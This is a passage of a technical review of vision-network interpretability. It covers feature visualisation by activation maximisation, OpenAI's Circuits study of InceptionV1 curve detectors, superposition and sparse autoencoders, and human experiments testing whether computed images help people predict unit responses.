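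The image computed to excite one unit near the end of the network looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that excited the unit most included both, along with whales and sharks. The unit may respond to anything underwater, or it may be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated patterns. Nguyen and colleagues tried two other methods on such units but could not settle the question.

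The starting image clearly influences these pictures. It supplies a colour scheme and a general layout, and when Nguyen and colleagues started from a blend of two photographs, the result usually showed one kind of scene or the other. In other cases they found that the starting image had little influence. A photograph of a stuffed pepper turned into a whole pepper, and for one unit inside the network, a white photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. When very different starting images lead to the same picture, that is better evidence about a unit than a picture that resembles its own starting image. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of facets to ten by hand, so that number is not a finding, and they leave open how to determine the true one.

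### A network that draws the picture

Later in 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced most of the hand-made constraints with an image generator. This is a network that takes a list of numbers, the code, and turns it into an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, while another network tried to tell its images from real ones. Activation maximisation then changes the code and leaves the pixels to the generator:

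y* = arg max *a*(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, taken over all codes y,

where G(y) is the image that the generator draws from code y. The program also keeps every number in the code within the range that real photographs commonly produce.

The results look almost like photographs, and many show a whole object in a plausible setting. Earlier work had suggested that such networks learn only a few distinguishing colours or textures for each class. Nguyen and colleagues conclude instead that even the last layer captures much of an object's overall structure, and they report evidence that this structure does not come from the generator. The same generator, trained on ImageNet photographs, also produced good images for a network that classifies places.

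But the generator restricts the search to images it can draw, and two of their results suggest that this affects what the viewer sees. For the same network under study, generators that start from convolutional-layer codes gave pictures with repeated fragments, while a generator for a later layer gave coherent objects. They suggest that the earlier codes are harder to optimise, which may be right, but a viewer who saw only one set of pictures would have drawn conclusions about the units that depended on which set it was. Picture quality also fell when they applied the generator to GoogLeNet, and fell further for ResNet. This may be because the designs of these networks are less like the one the generator was trained on, or because they are deeper. For units inside CaffeNet, the generator mostly gave realistic colours and textures, but it drew the faces of people and other animals poorly.

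### The method from 2017 to 2026

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's 2017 article *Feature Visualization* made computed images a standard way to inspect a network. The lucent library, a widely available program for the method, randomly shifts, rescales and rotates the image between steps so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. *Feature Visualization* maintains that optimisation, unlike photographs, "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". It also warns that such images alone will never give a satisfactory understanding.

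The method worked less well on deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, blame its reliance on tricks and propose a single constraint, MACO. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its contrast, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and changes only the phases, so the calculation cannot fill the picture with fine static. It needs no image generator. Fel and colleagues report clearer pictures, and better scores on a benchmark they introduced. But MACO fixes in advance how much coarse and fine detail the picture contains, regardless of what would excite the unit most. Natural magnitudes with random phases give something like clouds,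 so fixing the magnitudes doesn't guarantee a natural picture.

Researchers were still using activation maximisation in 2025, sometimes on newer targets. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. It uses the familiar constraints of a size penalty, total variation and random transformations. Other work uses real images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes showing the images that most activate a feature as a common method, but finds whole images uninformative for early features that respond to only one or two small patches, so it shows those patches instead.

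### Whether computed images take the same route as photographs

A computed image helps explain a unit only if the network processes it in roughly the way it processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They chose units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. If an image computed for the "cat" unit shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat.

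They compared activations layer by layer with a rank correlation, which is high when a layer's activations have nearly the same order of strength for two images. They then rescaled the correlation so that two photographs of different classes score 0 and two photographs of the same class score 1. Suppose that the correlation in some layer is 0.50 for two photographed cats, 0.30 for a photographed cat and a photographed aeroplane, and 0.32 for a photographed cat and a computed one. The computed cat then scores (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

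In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the scores were close to 0, meaning that the computed images were about as similar to photographs of their own class as photographs of unrelated classes are. Scores rose only in the last third. A different measure of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the computed images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

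To test whether the computed images score badly simply because they are unusual, Geirhos and colleagues drew their two standards from other collections of photographs, one of which contains only classes that InceptionV1 had never learned. Even in that collection, two photographs of the same class had more similar activations than a computed image and a photograph of its own class did, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the gap, although computed images may be much stranger than any photograph.

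Geirhos and colleagues sampled only ten classes, with ten computed images for each, because comparing all the photographs would have taken about eighteen hundred years. They used one network and the 2017 method, and tested only class units, which have the most layers before them. The result does not show how images for edge or texture detectors would fare. The correlation also depends on position, so an image that repeats a dog's head across the frame could score as less similar for that reason, though the position of the dog varies between photographs too. Within these limits, the result is strong evidence against reading a class picture as a record of how the network recognises the class.

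A high score would not have shown that the images are a reliable guide to what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, but whose computed image shows a realistic cow on grass. The image could pass the test and still lead a viewer to think the unit responds to cows. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its computed images mislead viewers while its behaviour on photographs stays practically the same.

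### What a maximum can guarantee

Their other argument is mathematical and does not depend on the choice of constraint. It concerns whether a user who is given the images that activate a unit most and least, along with those two activations, can predict the unit's activation for any other image.

A unit with a single input pixel *x* between 0 and 1 is enough to show the difficulty. Compare two possible units:

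*f*(*x*) = max(0, 2*x* − 1) and *g*(*x*) = min(1, 2*x*).

Both *f* and *g* have an activation of 0 at *x* = 0 and of 1 at *x* = 1, so the user may receive the same information about either. At *x* = 0.5, however, *f* is 0 and *g* is 1, so any prediction for this point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A user who ignored the pictures and always guessed 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5.

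Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same holds for neural networks in general. For every unit and every rule for predicting activations from the two extreme images, there is another possible unit with the same two images for which the rule's largest error is at least half of the unit's range. The user can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the activation only ever rises with the pixel values, or that the function consists of straight pieces, does not help. Better predictions can be guaranteed for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable. The user can also tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum if they know that it changes slowly enough from one image to the next.

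How much this matters depends on the theorem's assumptions. It assumes that the user knows only the extremes and the unit's general type, and must be right about every possible input, including images that no camera would produce. It also concerns the worst case, so it shows that misleading units can exist, but not how often training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they don't establish how often this happens. In experiments, people who had seen computed images predicted a unit's response better than chance, though photographs helped them more. This is compatible with the theorem, since a rule can work for many real units without being guaranteed to work.

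The theorem also applies, with small changes, to top-activating photographs. These photographs pass the comparison of processing routes by definition, but knowing a few more of a unit's maxima is not enough to determine how it responds to other inputs.

If simplicity makes pictures reliable, people should find simpler units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with existing data on 84 units. Units whose first optimisation steps changed direction less were somewhat easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the change in direction and the interpretability score. A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, was unrelated to the score. Geirhos and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

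### The case for continuing to use them

Geirhos and colleagues still consider computed images useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm an explanation. Like Olah and others before them, they recommend combining the images with examples from a dataset and with other methods. For example, researchers can use the picture of a cat's ear to form a hypothesis about a unit, then test it with photographs of cats with and without visible ears.

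*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defends computed images on the grounds that running many photographs through a network for every feature takes a great deal of computation, and the dataset may not contain the informative photograph. The paper attributes the problems with computed images to their constraints, which "may introduce external biases" when people design them by hand. Some recent methods use a written description to steer a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in stages. The paper objects that converting an image to words loses information, and proposes a method without that step. Better constraints could make the computed images more like natural ones, but the image that most excites a unit would still show little about how the unit responds to other images.

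Another way to defend a computed image is to test it on something other than the network that produced it. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, computed images to excite particular regions of the human visual system, using a model that predicts brain responses from a network's activations. They showed the images to people in a brain scanner and report that the method worked. The prediction could have failed, because the brain was not part of the optimisation. A high activation in the network itself does not test the image, because the image was optimised over hundreds of steps to produce it. A viewer's description of the image can still be tested on new photographs, where it might fail.

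## InceptionV1: about a thousand units described by hand

A description such as "this unit detects curves" is a hypothesis, and striking pictures aren't enough to test it. In 2020 and 2021, a team at OpenAI tested such descriptions on a single network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), and published the results in a series of articles named Circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers disagreed at the time about whether individual units had meaning. Some took this almost for granted, while others thought that networks rely mainly on texture and that their colleagues had misread the units. The team had spent thousands of hours studying individual units and had come to believe that most were understandable.

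### Sorting the first five layers

They began with the five layers nearest the image, which contain 1,056 units. They looked at computed images, at photographs that activate a unit, at its connections to the layer before, and at how the next layer uses it. They then sorted the units into families. A family is a set of units in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as lines at different angles. These are some of the main kinds they describe:

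| Layer | Kinds of unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gabor filters (striped patches that detect edges) and colour contrast |
| 2 | Edges regardless of their exact position or which side is dark; colour contrast |
| 3 | Lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners, textures, one tiny circle |
| 4 | Curves, small circles and eyes, triangles, absence of colour, changes from fine to coarse detail |
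| 5 | Boundaries between objects, cleaner curves, spirals, parted fur, very small heads |

The two families make up about 85% of the first layer, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article on the project. Viewers noticed the same two kinds among AlexNet's 96 filters. They are messier in InceptionV1, possibly because the training signal reached the early layers only weakly.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in the fourth layer that respond where one side of a patch has fine detail and the other has only coarse detail, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Nobody had been looking for these units, and the team was surprised to find them while working through the early layers. Inspection can reveal features that nobody was looking for, which is an advantage over searching a network for a list of concepts drawn up in advance.

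The team warn that the families are "ad-hoc, human defined collections". They suspect some are real, but call many others categories of convenience or say they have little confidence in them. A few units have whole articles to themselves, while the team spent only a few minutes on many others. In his conference slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) estimates that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers, which leaves around 200 of the 1,056 units there without a good description. Some units in the fifth layer, for instance, seem partway to detecting animal parts but still respond to many other things.

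This sorting partly provides what Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson asked for in 2018, since it shows how common each kind of detector is. The third layer, for example, has only one detector of tiny circles, which a density threshold might well discard. The fourth layer combines this kind of detector with early curve detectors to detect small circles and eyes. The team knew the tiny-circle unit was meaningful because they had looked at what it does and where its output goes.

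The shares are only as reliable as the boundaries between families. One person drafted the grouping using the whole team's knowledge, and the team leaves open whether another taxonomy would be better.

### Ten units under close study

The team chose ten units in the fifth layer to examine much more closely. All ten seemed to detect curves, each at a different orientation. Curves were a good test case because they are more complex than edges, which researchers agreed that networks detect, and simpler than things like ears, which many doubted that networks detect. They are also easy to draw by computer. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) makes several claims that need separate evidence: that curves themselves cause the response, that the units respond to curves of many sizes and colours, that the units have no meaningful second function, and that together they cover all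 orientations.

Computed images support the first claim. Every image the team optimised for one of these units contained a curve, even when they added a term that rewards different-looking results. This counts against the unit responding to something that only accompanies curves in photographs, and makes it unlikely that some unrelated pattern excites the unit about as strongly. But Cammarata and colleagues accept that a unit could behave quite differently at weaker activations, so they turned to photographs.

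They focused on one unit, number 379, which is active in 11% of cases across the dataset. They sampled photographs from its full range of activations, including the negative values that the network replaces with zero. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the expected orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves turned by more than 45 degrees.

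To check this impression, Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. The unit's activations fell in clearly different ranges for the four groups. He could not have made this comparison using only the nine images that activated the unit most.

After labelling hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. To find out what the unit had responded to, the team used attribution. Before negative values are set to zero, the unit's value is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, plus a constant, so each weighted activation is one earlier unit's contribution. If three earlier units have activations of 3, 0 and 2, and weights of 4, 5 and −1, their contributions are 12, 0 and −2. The team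 then computed an image that excites the earlier units in proportion to the size of their contributions.

Many of the photographs that activate unit 379 most strongly show clocks, and attribution indicated that the unit was responding to their curved edges. Attribution also revealed subtle curves in images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, and the team concluded that the unit seems to outperform a person in such cases. This last conclusion is weaker than it looks, because many of the earlier units with large weights detect curves and lines, so a picture computed from them would tend to contain curves even if the photograph did not.

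Strong activations are so rare that they don't show up on an ordinary plot of how often each level occurs. An estimate from the hand-made labels suggests that most images of curves produce a weak response or none. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors and partly to the rarity of clear curves. They argue for weighting each activation by its size, because a strong one has more effect on the next layer. If a unit has 90 activations of 1 and 10 of 9, the strong ones are a tenth of the cases but supply half of the total output. Weighted this way, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's output. The team consider this consistent with a curve detector and attribute the rest to labelling errors or responses to noisy images. The result is still much less tidy than the top images suggest, since nearly half of the unit's output comes from images in which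 a careful viewer saw no matching curve.

### Turning photographs and drawing curves

The next experiment tested whether the ten units detect the same thing at different angles. The team took photographs that activate one unit and rotated them step by step. As the first unit's activation fell, the next unit's rose. If one of the ten had instead detected clocks or dark arcs, its activation would not have risen as its neighbour's fell.

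Photographs don't come with a record of each curve's radius and angle, so the team also drew their own curves and varied these two properties systematically. The simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, so the units don't need a clock, wheel or other real object in the picture. The units responded to a wide range of radii, and the team confirmed that colour and brightness made little difference.

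The team also tested the curve units with drawings of corners. A corner activated a unit when one of its two sides lay in the right direction, and did so most strongly when the two sides together came closest to the expected curve. The response grew as the team rounded the corner into an arc. The units also respond partially to straight edges within a narrow range of angles, so "curve detector" describes only the peak of a gradual response. The drawings also revealed a weakness that photographs had not shown, which is that tiny changes in angle or curvature, some barely visible, could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

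One feature of the response remains unexplained. The computed images show short lines at right angles to the curve, and the units respond a little more strongly when such lines are present. Cammarata and colleagues call this combing and found it in many networks, including some trained on photographs of places. It could reflect the spokes of wheels and the markings on clocks, help to detect fur, or be a side effect of how a network builds curve detectors. After months of study, the researchers could not say whether combing has anything to do with curves.

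### Reading the weights and setting them by hand

Besides recording how the units respond, the team examined how the network computes those responses. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector in the fourth layer to each full one in the fifth. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc, so the later unit adds up evidence of small curves along a larger one. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the arc are negative. The pattern rotates with the later unit's orientation, so someone who understands one of the ten full detectors largely understands the rest.

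The unit might also respond to something that none of the images contained. No set of images can rule this out, but the weights provide some evidence. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second trigger in them, though they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. They also simplified the calculation by combining two successive steps in the grids and leaving out the removal of negative values between them. They found that units in the next layer use the curve detectors as one would expect, to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

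As a final test, they built curve detectors without training. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, following the team's account of how edges become lines and lines become curves. *Curve Circuits*, by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), compares the hand-made detectors with the natural ones on drawn curves and finds that they respond similarly across a range of radii and orientations. A vague or mistaken account would probably not have produced a working detector. But the comparison used drawings, and the hand-made network, which has around 50,000 weights, did not handle varied colours and textures as the trained one does. The test shows that the described method is enough to detect curves, though the trained network may also do other things.

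The slides also report a test on InceptionV1, whose later layers contain separate units that respond to animals' heads facing left and facing right. When the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as expected from their description of the unit.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on it, and they came to think that a complete investigation would fill a book. At three months for every ten units, one person would need 250 years to study the whole network. They argue that such depth is seldom necessary, because they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. The slow work did mostly confirm their first impression. But they had chosen the curve family because it was easy to test, so we can infer little from it about how often first impressions are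 wrong for units deeper in the network.

### Units with several meanings

The claim that the ten units cover all orientations does not quite fit the team's own results. A circular plot of each unit's response to curves at different angles has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Cammarata and colleagues note that other units in the layer, which they call "double curve" detectors, respond to curves at two very different orientations and help fill the gaps.

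A double curve detector may be an example of a wider problem. Olah and colleagues describe a unit deeper in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images computed to activate it show whiskers, shiny bonnets and furry legs rather than a subtle property common to all three, so the unit is polysemantic. Such units make weights much harder to interpret. If two connected units have five meanings each, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

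Olah and colleagues found a clue to how polysemantic units arise. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no comparable unit and instead spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. The team calls this superposition and suggests that it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

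For example, a layer with four units can represent six patterns, because four units form six pairs and each pattern can have its own pair. A car might activate units 1 and 2, and a dog's snout units 1 and 3. When only one pattern is present, the next layer can use the active pair to distinguish it from the others. But each unit belongs to three pairs, so it responds to three unrelated patterns. The scheme fails if several patterns occur together, because the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 contain the same four units as the pairs 1–3 and 2–4. It works for cars and dogs because they rarely appear in the same place.

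Someone inspecting these four units one at a time finds four confusing detectors and cannot count the six patterns. In his slides, Olah asked whether there might be "hidden features" that nobody sees because they are always small parts of many units.

### Detectors in the gaps

Researchers can look for such hidden features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations, x, as a sum of learned directions:

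x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each direction *d* is a fixed combination of units, each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present, and *b* is a constant. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and a penalty that keeps most of the *f* values at zero. When every direction has length 1, the penalty is λ times the sum of the *f* values.

In the four-unit example, a car produces the activations 1, 1, 0, 0. Describing it with single units takes two values of 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. One direction halfway between units 1 and 2 can describe it with a single value of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a list with one direction for each of the six patterns if the layer mostly contains one pattern at a time.

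Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the five layers the Circuits team had sorted. To study the same model, she first corrected a difference in the lucent library's copy of the network that changed its behaviour considerably. She then sampled activations at ten positions in each training photograph, favouring positions with strong activations, and trained on five billion of them. For the fourth and fifth layers, she gave the autoencoder eight times as many directions as there were units.

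Gorton judged what each direction detects by computing images for it and looking at photographs sampled from ten equal intervals of its activation, so that she did not rely only on the strongest examples. She then used the Circuits team's method of drawing curves at many radii and angles. Some directions closely matched the known curve units. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at orientations that no single unit detected. These detectors are combinations of units, so the Circuits team could have inspected every unit in the layer without seeing them.

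Gorton's autoencoder also separated some of the mixtures. It divided one unit in the second layer, which the team had been unable to classify, into detectors of brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. A unit in the fifth layer that responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, turned out to combine a general boundary detector with one specific to fur. The person inspecting that unit had fairly described what it responds to but had not separated its two components.

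The double curve detector was less straightforward because it split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that the features found, and how many there are, depend partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

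Gorton calls her paper a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count. She assumed that each feature would lie within one branch, which is a part of a layer that uses one size of filter, so she trained on a single branch in each of the two later layers. In subsequent experiments she found that many features are spread over several branches. Curve detectors are among the most concentrated, with up to about 80% of a feature's positive weight in one branch, so this problem affects her main result less than it might affect others. But an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss features that extend across several, just as a person looking at one unit does.

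### One loop of curves

Adding detectors to fill the gaps has no obvious stopping point, because a curve can have any orientation and a longer list of directions could divide the circle more finely. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the network represents orientation as one continuous feature, and that both the units and the autoencoder's directions give a "fractured view" of it. Cammarata, who had labelled the curve images by hand, co-wrote the paper.

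Their method replaces single directions with blocks, which are small groups of directions that become active together. For each set of activations, the program keeps only the few blocks that respond most strongly. A block's overall strength indicates whether its feature is present, and the values inside the block indicate which version. For curves, the strength would indicate whether there is a curve, and the values would give its angle.

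Fel and colleagues allowed each block 16 directions. They found one block that stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, whereas each unit and each autoencoder direction responded only within a narrow range. As they turned the drawn curve through a full circle, the block's values traced a closed loop. They then described this loop as a sum of regular oscillations, or harmonics:

m(θ) = Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

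Here m(θ) is the block's contribution for a curve at angle θ, minus its average contribution over all angles, and a_ω and b_ω are fixed lists of numbers. The first harmonic repeats every 360 degrees, so it distinguishes a curve from the same curve upside down. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for both. The third repeats every 120 degrees. These three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance, and the other harmonics account for the remaining 11%.

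These shares make it possible to estimate what a single detector reading from the loop would look like. Suppose that each harmonic traces a round loop, that the loops lie at right angles to one another, and that the detector's weights point to one orientation. Its response then falls off as follows:

| Angle from the detector's own orientation | First harmonic alone | First three harmonics |
|---|---|---|
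| 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 45° | 71% | 37% |
| 60° | 50% | 10% |
| 90° | 0% | −20% |
| 180° | −100% | −60% |

With three harmonics, the response has a fairly narrow peak and turns negative for curves that face another way, which is roughly how the units studied by hand behave. The loop itself is continuous, but ten such detectors spaced unevenly around it would leave gaps between them, and an autoencoder with more directions would fill those gaps.

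Fel and colleagues recognise that finding harmonics proves little, because any repeating signal is a sum of them if one uses enough. They therefore compare their result with a null baseline and report that it is "far from random". If eight harmonics had shared the variance equally, the first three would have carried 37.5% of it instead of 89%. The strength of this evidence depends on what kind of randomness the baseline contains. When rotating the curve slightly changes the activations only slightly, most of the variance tends to lie in the slowest harmonics anyway, so a random but equally smooth loop would be a harder test than scrambled values.

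Cammarata and colleagues had noticed that curve units in the third and fourth layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Fel and colleagues believe the explanation is that units whose responses repeat every 180 degrees read from the second harmonic. The second harmonic has the same period, which is consistent with this, but other ways of combining edges could produce the same repetition.

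The method was designed to find loops, so it might have found one for that reason alone. Fel and colleagues tested it on artificial data built from known shapes, including circles and spheres. Their blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, while a sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. So the method can find loops that are there, and an autoencoder can break them up. But the artificial data fit the method's assumption that activations are sums of a few such shapes, and a trained network's activations may not.

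The result largely confirms the hand-made account. The team had said that these units respond to curves, differ in orientation, and belong together as a family, and all three statements fit the loop. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson found a similar arrangement in their work on weights, with edge filters forming a circle. "Ten curve detectors" is a correct count of units, but if the loop is real, neither it nor the autoencoder's longer list is a count of features. How common curve detection is in this layer therefore depends on whether we count the ten units, the several more entries on the autoencoder's list, or the one loop.

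Fel and colleagues go further and call the autoencoder's many curve features an artefact of the method and "not a property of the network". That criticism is harder to apply to the network's own units, which provide the values that the next layer receives. The next layer can combine those values to recover a continuous angle, but it could also use a few of the units separately. One could test this by moving the activations a short way along the loop and checking whether the later circle and spiral detectors respond as they would to a slightly rotated curve.

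## Experiments on whether people understand what they are shown

Cammarata and colleagues tested their account of the curve detectors for months, but they were experts checking their own idea. In 2020, researchers in Tübingen began using methods from the psychology of perception to study whether other people learn anything from pictures of a unit. They reasoned that someone who understands a unit should be able to predict its response to a new photograph, so their experiments measure how often people predict correctly.

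### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used a forced-choice test. One side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate a unit strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the photograph they think activates the unit strongly by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

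For one unit in an early layer of InceptionV1, the two sets of reference images differ in whether their stripes are horizontal or vertical. Suppose the strong set has the horizontal stripes. The participant notices horizontal stripes in one of the new photographs and clicks on the 3 below it. A green box then appears around the correct photograph. Eight of the ten participants chose correctly for this unit when the reference images were photographs, and seven did when the reference images were computed, with surprisingly unclear stripes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses the share of participants who choose correctly as its human measure of how interpretable a unit is, so participants never have to name the feature.

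In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with photographs as references and in 82% with images computed by the 2017 method. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. Photographs also made them faster by an average of 3.7 seconds on the trials they got right. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline for the computed images.

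The second experiment had 23 participants, and the 13 without expertise did about as well as the experts. With only one strong image for reference, participants scored 73% for photographs and about 64% for computed images. With nine strong and nine weak images, they scored 91% and 72%. Participants in the first experiment had scored 82% with the same arrangement of computed images, so the exact figure depends a good deal on the units and people tested.

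Published galleries often show units chosen because they are easy to interpret. Borowski and colleagues compared nine such units with randomly chosen ones and found at most a small advantage for the hand-picked units. Difficulty also varied between units in ways they couldn't explain. For one unit, only four of ten people chose correctly with computed images, but nine did with photographs. For another, people did better with the computed images. The researchers report that they were often surprised participants had found the right answer at all.

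One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the two new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units respond to natural images. That is a good reason to test with photographs, but it does not show that participants knew which part of a photograph the unit responded to.

### Covering part of a photograph

If computed images separate causes from correlations, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) claimed, they should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes a unit's activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 18 units of InceptionV1.

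The experimenters took a photograph that activated a unit strongly and made two copies, each with a square covering 16% of the image. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Four groups saw reference images, all of them strongly activating. The first group saw computed images, the second photographs, the third a mixture of the two, and the fourth photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. A fifth group saw no references.

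Each group had 50 people recruited online, who each answered 18 main trials. The group without references scored 60%. The group with computed images scored about 67%, and the other three scored between 66% and 67%. Seeing the references raised the average from about 11 correct answers out of 18 to about 12. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the result.

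Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated how well simple rules that ignore the unit would do. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives the right answer 63% of the time, as does choosing the copy whose square covers the area with less variation in colour and brightness. Participants shown the best reference images scored about four percentage points higher.

The square limits what this experiment can show. A square placed over an eye that a unit responds to also covers much of the face, and the two squares can overlap. Performance improved when the two copies differed more in activation, and a few units were easy, including one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern. But these limits applied equally to all five groups, and the computed images gave no measurable advantage over the photographs they were meant to improve on.

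### Nine networks of different sizes

These two studies examined a single network from 2014. Newer networks could be expected to be easier to understand, because a network with more units has less need to mix several features in one unit, and networks trained on more images make decisions more like those of people. To test this, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave online participants the forced-choice test for nine networks. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million. Two were vision transformers. Most had learned from about a million labelled photographs, but two of the nine had learned from 400 million images with text.

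They drew 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 responses per unit. Across the project, over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the attention checks. With photographs as references, the average score was about 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Photographs helped more than computed images in all seven networks where the researchers compared the two.

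Units differed much more than networks did. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to predict which units would be easy from the depth of their layer, how concentrated their activation was in the image, and how rarely they were active. None of these predictors was reliable, except that units in later layers were easier in the two networks trained on 400 million images.

They then made the test harder for two versions of a convolutional network called ResNet-50. The reference images stayed the same, but the two new photographs no longer came from the ends of the unit's range. In the mildest version of this harder test, the strong photograph still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of the training photographs did. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were computed images. Units that were easy in the original test did not necessarily stay easy.

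A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, but about 12,800 of the 1.28 million training images activate it more. The original test used only the 200 strongest or so. The experiment supports the concern that a unit's strongest images reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair because the new photographs might belong to a separate group with a different meaning. In a sample of 15 units, the activations declined smoothly towards the top, with no separate peaks. However, a unit's meaning can change gradually without producing a second peak, so the new photographs could still have a different meaning.

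### Finding the answer by elimination

Participants can answer a forced-choice trial correctly without knowing what activates the unit, and this flaw affects all comparisons between networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reprints a trial from the 2023 study in which the weak reference images make it easy to see that the unit does not detect corn, but it is hard to say what the unit does detect. If one of the two new photographs shows corn, the participant can rule it out and correctly choose the other.

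Colin and colleagues measured how much this matters by repeating the test for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They kept the weak reference images but replaced the strong ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images show little or nothing of what activates the unit, so people who relied on understanding the feature should have scored 50%. For ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials. Both results are too far above 50% to be plausibly due to chance.

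In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 had scored 80%. These are the same scores with the new baselines taken into account:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above the baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Points available above the baseline | 40.0 | 46.4 |
| Share of the available points | 57.5% | 56.9% |

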